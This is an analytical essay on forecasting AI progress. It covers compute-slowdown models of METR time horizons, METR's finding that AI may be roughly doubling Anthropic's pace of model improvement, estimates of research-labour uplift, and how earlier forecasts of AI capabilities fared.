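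After that, compute would grow only slightly faster than chips get cheaper. Pretraining compute is on course to grow about 2,000-fold this decade. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 23 years, which is why Nesov estimates that repeating this decade's scaling will take until about 2050. At 1.55-fold a year, which allows for slowly rising investment, it would take 17 years. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that the slowdown will first appear in power use, with training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028 instead of the 5 gigawatts that the 2022–2026 trend implies.

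Nesov gave two further reasons for pessimism. Companies will run out of natural text at about the same time, and RL might mostly draw out abilities that models already learned in pretraining, in which case its gains would run out too. There is no sign so far that RL's gains are running out. RL improved models with roughly GPT-4o's pretraining loss by 22 points, and horizons have kept growing since.

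The argument about money is stronger, but it applies only to compute and depends on AI's revenue staying modest. It also assumed larger training runs than companies seem to have needed. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered a guess for the first frontier model of 2027 from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27. The largest site of 2026 could train a model using about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 40 times as much as most of that year's Claude models used. A company could therefore keep enlarging its training runs for some years after its stock of chips stopped growing, though the extra compute would have to come from experiments.

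### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that turns slower compute growth into later dates. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

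Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage increase in horizon from 1% more effective compute. Growth rates are logarithmic, so 3.8-fold growth a year is a rate of ln(3.8), or 1.34. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be 0.95, based on an earlier estimate. The horizon then grows at a rate of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 1.34 = 1.18 a year, so it doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. Training compute and algorithms contribute about equally to this growth, but growth in compute also drives the progress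 in algorithms, so halving it would halve the growth of the horizon.

The model holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose almost linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

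They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the slowdown would delay 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown begins.

Those dates start from 2025 AI models, and horizons have since grown faster than the forecast assumed. The table repeats the calculation starting from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, assuming that compute grows 3.8-fold a year until the start of 2029 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards. After that slowdown, each doubling takes four times as long.

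| Milestone | 131-day doublings, no slowdown | 131-day doublings, slowdown | 196-day doublings, no slowdown | 196-day doublings, slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month, 50% success | June 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 | February 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | August 2028 | August 2028 | December 2029 | August 2032 |
| One year, 80% success | December 2029 | September 2032 | November 2031 | April 2040 |

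A slowdown in 2029 would affect only the milestones AI hasn't reached by then, but for those it can matter more than any other assumption. Someone who trusts the slower trend and expects an Automated Coder to need a one-year horizon at 80% reliability would have to push the date back by more than eight years.

However, the formula predicted 2026 poorly. If Anthropic's training runs stayed about the same size while its experiment compute grew fivefold a year, horizons should have doubled about once a year, but they doubled roughly every four months. Some of the difference may come from better use of RL, which the experiments on Llama and Qwen could not capture.

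The rest may come from research labor, which the model deliberately excludes. Its second equation treats experiment compute as the only bottleneck and includes no researchers, human or artificial. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process begins. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

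An appendix adds research labour to the second equation and gives it about two-thirds of the weight. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, so human hiring hardly changes the result. AI labour could grow much faster. If it increased the effective research workforce tenfold every year, then under the same equation, horizons would double about once a year even with no growth in compute. That result assumes that more researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, however large the imbalance becomes.

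## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Research labour can grow tenfold in a year only if AI supplies most of it. The best public evidence that this may have begun comes from METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's access and its main measurement

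METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

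The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
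| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making roughly two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend is the better guide.

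METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI supplies 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.72, close to the 1.7-fold speedup behind the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.

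### What outsiders can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

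Outsiders can partly check the change in pace. On the AECI scores that Kaplan published in December, Anthropic gained 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16 a year. At that rate, its score would have reached 151 in October 2025. Its unreleased model of November 2026 scores 186.3. Rising from 151 to that score in the 13 months between those dates requires about 32 points a year, twice the earlier rate. This agrees with METR, but it relies on three scores, all from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can test the unreleased model.

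They can't check METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration is due to AI because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. They also can't check METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was in sight for the next twelve months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The assessment showed that Anthropic's own estimate was close to an important threshold in its safety policy. Under that policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly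 be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already had.

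### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Suppose algorithms supplied a share s of progress before the acceleration, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If algorithms now improve a times as fast, then:

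overall pace = s × a + (1 − s)

For an overall pace of 2, a must be 1 + 1/s, which is 2.5 if algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

The second step separates labour from experiments, since researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. The usual simple model is:

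a = L^w × E^(1 − w)

L is the factor by which AI multiplies research labour, E is the factor by which experiment compute exceeds its earlier trend, and w is the weight on labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally (w = 0.5) and that experiment compute stayed on trend (E = 1). L then equals a², which gives four to nine times as much effective labour.

The third step assumes that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Suppose that a year of progress at the old pace makes the next idea twice as hard to find, and that algorithms have improved 2.5 times as fast for four months. Researchers have then made ten months of progress in four, and the extra six months make ideas 1.4 times as hard to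 find. The labour required rises from 6.25 times the old level to 12.5 times. Cotra estimates about 10 times, though substantially more or less is plausible.

Cotra compares ten times the labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup however many people it hired. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift from internal models, close to Cotra's figure.

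The second step matters most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a labour weight of 0.55 and describes 0.7 and 0.3 as somewhat plausible. The table shows how much labour each weight implies, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Weight on labour | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
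| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

If experiments matter much more than labour, AI must already have multiplied labour by 10 to 39 to cause most of a doubling in progress. That is hard to believe when OpenAI's agents still fail most half-day tasks without help. So a forecaster who thinks compute is the main bottleneck in research has reason to doubt either that progress has doubled or that AI caused most of the increase.

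The assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend may also be wrong. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would want to buy them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%.

The formulas above give a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute both rose to 2.5 times their trend, algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast. The overall pace would then double if algorithms had supplied two-thirds of progress. With a labour weight of 0.55, the extra labour alone would have multiplied the overall pace by only 1.44, which is 44% of the acceleration.

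METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Public figures for Anthropic's total spending on compute show no obvious jump, but experiments could have taken a growing share if its training runs stayed about the same size.

### A lower estimate from code

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the labour uplift from how much code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else, in which case their total output would have risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If it is a poor substitute, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, and researchers had more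 time left for other work.

But the extra code may be worth less. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool that maps a project's dependencies. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

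With Redwood Research's weights, a 2.5-fold uplift makes the overall pace about 1.4 times what it was. That matches METR's figure for all developers and is within the range that would not surprise METR. The uplift would have had to quadruple in about five months to reach Cotra's tenfold figure by October. Some of the difference arises because Kwa left out any speedup of non-coding work. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.8 would become 3.2. The two estimates are still far enough apart that the tenfold figure is better treated as a consequence of METR's doubling than as separate evidence for it.

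### Full automation sooner, or progress that keeps accelerating

If AI is already helping this much, full automation of AI research is probably closer. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence for this, and moderate evidence for the separate claim that progress would keep accelerating after full automation with compute held fixed.

The second depends on a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, and the added effort produces still better models. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement raises research effort by more than it raises the effort needed for the next improvement.

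The table shows what happens if the amount of compute stays fixed and each doubling of software efficiency quadruples the labour AI supplies but takes twice as much effort as the last.

| Weight on labour | Research effort after one doubling | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 0.76 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.32 |

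In the top two rows, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. Progress could still be much faster at first than it was before full automation, and Davidson stresses that full automation would greatly speed up progress even without further acceleration.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about the link between better models and more labour. AI seems to have added a great deal of labour during only about two years' worth of progress on the index. The findings are less informative about whether extra labour can keep raising research effort without more compute. The doubling counts against the extreme view that labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test a more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute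 would cap the speedup at several times today's pace. On that view, the weight on labour would fall as AI added more of it, and a company could move from the second row of the table to the fourth.

Historical data don't settle this either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace research compute, but its two versions of the model gave divergent results. Algorithms that help only in large training runs are a further concern.

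The last link in the loop runs from research effort to better models. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that the pace of progress has doubled, but doubts that AI added much labour, needs another explanation for the speedup. Unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up, the remaining explanation is that a given amount of research now produces more progress than expected, which also strengthens the loop. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project and thinks it "could still go either way".

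An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, picking speeds up until those branches are bare, then depends on people again until someone builds a taller robot. In a July note on the economics of AI improving itself, METR (2026) lists other reasons an acceleration might end, including shortages of data or compute for experiments, and AI that gets better at research tasks without getting better at much else. METR did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

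### Doubts about the size and the cause

The AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, so it could rise quickly while models' research judgement improves slowly. METR found that even the best model was only borderline at designing evaluations, which suggests such a gap.

Time horizons show less sign of acceleration than the index does. They doubled about every 110 days in METR's November update, compared with every 89 days in its January measurement for models released since 2024. The two figures come from different sets of tasks and cover every developer, so they don't refute the result for Anthropic. But if AI had doubled the pace of progress across the industry, horizons should have started doubling much faster.

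Surveys of staff probably exaggerate AI's help. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. People use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data, and count the time it would have taken to build them by hand as time saved. METR's own staff, who knew how far developers in its 2025 trial had overestimated AI's help, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

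Staff at Anthropic report a 12-fold uplift. If that figure refers to speed, and overstates value in the same proportion, the true uplift is 6- to 8-fold, which is still within Cotra's range of four to nine. But nobody has shown that the proportion is the same, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the labour uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.55-fold, compared with 4-fold in Anthropic's survey.

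The change in slope has several possible causes besides AI's help. Mythos was a new and larger class of model, which could have produced a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit one step at Mythos with no other change in pace. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope that becomes 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

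The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause of the acceleration at the start. According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff were merging about 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025 as before, which is an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's method. With Redwood Research's weights, that would have raised the overall pace by about 20%. If the index started rising almost twice as fast in October 2025, something else must have caused much of the acceleration, which is consistent with METR's view of late 2025. AI could have become the main cause during 2026, but there would then be less than a year of data on the part of the acceleration that matters most for forecasts.

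### Measuring whether the acceleration lasts

More scores from the same index would help, but slowly. dprkay estimates that scores have recently risen by 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. The table compares three scenarios, all starting from 186, the score of Anthropic's November model.

| What happens next | Score in May 2027 | Score in November 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pace falls back to 15 points a year | 194 | 201 |
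| The pace stays at 29 points a year | 201 | 215 |
| The pace doubles again over the year | 204 | 228 |

It should be possible to tell a single step up from a lasting doubling within about six months. Telling a steady doubling from a compounding acceleration will take longer, because the two differ by only three points in May. dprkay notes two cases in which apparent versions of the same underlying model score 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. By the time the difference is clear, the AI Futures Project's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher might already have come true.

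A better test would hold compute fixed. Every few months, a company could give its researchers and their current AI systems the same compute budget for experiments, and measure how far they reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The company should measure that level partly on long, open-ended tasks that the researchers had not trained the model for. If the reductions kept getting larger, the feedback loop would be strengthening without extra hardware. If they were large at first and then shrank towards the old rate, AI would have found the easy improvements and then run short of them.

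Companies could partly answer this question by publishing how much compute they use for experiments and how much more efficient their training becomes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. The compute figures would help test Tadepalli's explanation. The share of research done by AI is harder to interpret because, as Redwood Research points out, AI could do 90% of the work and still help far less than making every researcher ten times faster would.

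## How earlier forecasts and earlier jumps turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to score. Most of those made since 2022 underestimated how fast progress would be, though some well-informed people overestimated it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took between six and 18. Critics had accused Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but several of his own numbers turned out too low.

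| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
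| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the best score in December 2024 was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. By the end of 2025 those odds had doubled about five times, which gives 40%. Another nine months at that rate would give about 90%, close to the actual 94%, whereas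 adding percentage points at the 2025 rate would give only 69%. (The growth wasn't smooth, since a single model, OpenAI's o3, supplied about four of the five doublings.)

Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd himself gave AI a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. At a constant hazard rate, that is a 7% or 8% chance by the end of 2026. By Todd's account, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes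 problem, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

### Tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that panel, also held a tournament in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

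| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the two groups' median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50. So the low AI forecasts don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either.

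Forecasters were still too cautious in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its panel expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling every 216 days, which is slower than METR's trend since 2019. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

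The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. METR's November estimate suggests that the best models may already be close to that horizon.

Forecasters who followed AI closely were better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

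| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert standard) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real code) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

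Revenue from customers was almost twice what these enthusiasts expected, which is some evidence against the view that usefulness lags far behind benchmarks.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, counted from the scenario's release in April 2025, that transition would run from December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

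### Greenblatt and Cotra

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year. He thought companies' rapid scaling of reinforcement learning could plausibly bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this jump had not happened; METR had measured GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but Greenblatt expected them to double every 170 days over the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

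The eight-hour horizon arrived about six months later than he had thought it might. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 to three and a half hours. If that horizon had doubled every 170 days, it would have reached about seven hours by February 2026 and 24 hours by November. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February, and by November the horizon was about a working week.

Greenblatt then reversed himself in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), putting the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and agents were completing software projects that would take a person months, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. On such projects, an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails. He estimated that agents' 50%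 horizon on these projects was about 20 times what METR measured on its own tasks; he had expected it to be four times. He also thought that models' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents.

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. She set this slightly above METR's long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but it soon looked too low. After Opus 4.6 appeared in February, she guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December.

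METR's estimate of about a working week is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half the March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones Cotra had in mind. But it suggests the January forecast was too low by less than a factor of two, and that Cotra overcorrected after one very noisy measurement.

Another forecast from January has turned out worse. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five things that AI probably still couldn't do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish, but by October OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture.

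### Emergence and the choice of metric

An older dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how they are scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models were very bad at adding three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

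Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the metric. On a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the reported cases used one of two metrics that give no partial credit. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
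| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per token can rise steadily while the score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jump in arithmetic scores became a smooth curve. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a stricter metric.

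Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to match exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the usual multiple-choice score a harsh metric, because it ignores how much probability the model gave to the right answer.

Both papers can be right about what matters to a forecaster. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its user sees a real jump when the last errors disappear. A forecaster could have predicted that jump, but only by knowing which error rate to track and how low it had to go. METR's time horizon helps similarly by combining tasks that models go from failing to passing into a fairly steady trend. But forecasters can't use a smooth curve for models trained in one way to predict when a new training method will arrive.

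### The reasoning models of 2024

The first reasoning models used such a method. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and in December it announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Giving partial credit would hardly make that jump look gradual, because the improvement came between one model and the next.

Few forecasters seem to have expected o3's result on FrontierMath. Cotra answered the 2025 survey about a week before o3 was announced, and FrontierMath was the only one of the main benchmarks on which her forecast was too low, though she still came third out of 421. Some of the others answered after the o3 results were public, so the median forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks.

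In practice, o3 was a smaller jump than the benchmark suggested. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that its December results went well beyond what people had anticipated, but that the release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. Reasoning models also may not explain the whole acceleration, since Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024, before o1. That date comes from fitting lines to noisy scores, so it could be off by some months.

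In August 2025 Greenblatt thought the data might show a one-time bump at o3, followed by a return to the old rate of growth. METR put o3's time horizon at about two hours in April 2025. Growth at the old rate, doubling every 196 days, would have brought the horizon to about 16 hours by November 2026, while doubling every 131 days would have brought it to about 44 hours. METR's estimate of a working week is much closer to 44 hours, so the faster growth lasted, whether or not reasoning models started it.

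### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, noted that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's internal index. Outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's index. A reader pointed out that both comparisons used the same Anthropic scores, but the second converted them to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos therefore stood out much more against earlier Claude models, which had lagged on Epoch AI's index, than against the whole field.

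Before METR measured Mythos, Todd said its 80% horizon should be about six hours if the model was as far ahead of trend as Anthropic's index implied. METR's result was about half that. Opus 4.6, which was roughly on trend, had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and two more months of ordinary growth would have raised that to between an hour and a half and two hours. On this measure, Mythos was two to four months ahead of trend.

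Mythos had a larger advantage in hacking. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Someone who knew Anthropic's training plans might therefore have foreseen part of the jump. If the larger size fully explains the jump, a forecast for 2030 should move earlier by a few months at most. A lasting doubling of the pace would move it much more, because four years of progress would take only two. One model isn't enough evidence to tell which is true, and the stronger evidence for a faster pace comes from the models Anthropic built afterwards.

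### How far to trust the record

The record supports starting from the recent trend, without assuming that progress will soon slow to an older average. It gives much weaker support for expecting progress to be faster than the recent trend. Cotra's March guess was probably too high, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred.

There were also fewer separate surprises than it seems. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. But better language models raise all four scores together. If the results were perfectly linked, the chance of all four would be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, so the experts would have had one moderate surprise.

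Nearly all these forecasts also cover the same few years of fast progress. An analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, published in July 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). Expecting everything early because of the past 18 months could prove wrong if growth in compute slows, just as expecting delays because of that earlier record would have proved wrong after 2022.

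The record also looks different depending on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Only one of the five settled so far, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The misses include AI writing 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five memorable claims are a poor sample, but so are forecasts that people revisit because events proved them interesting. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey are better evidence because their organisers fixed the questions beforehand.

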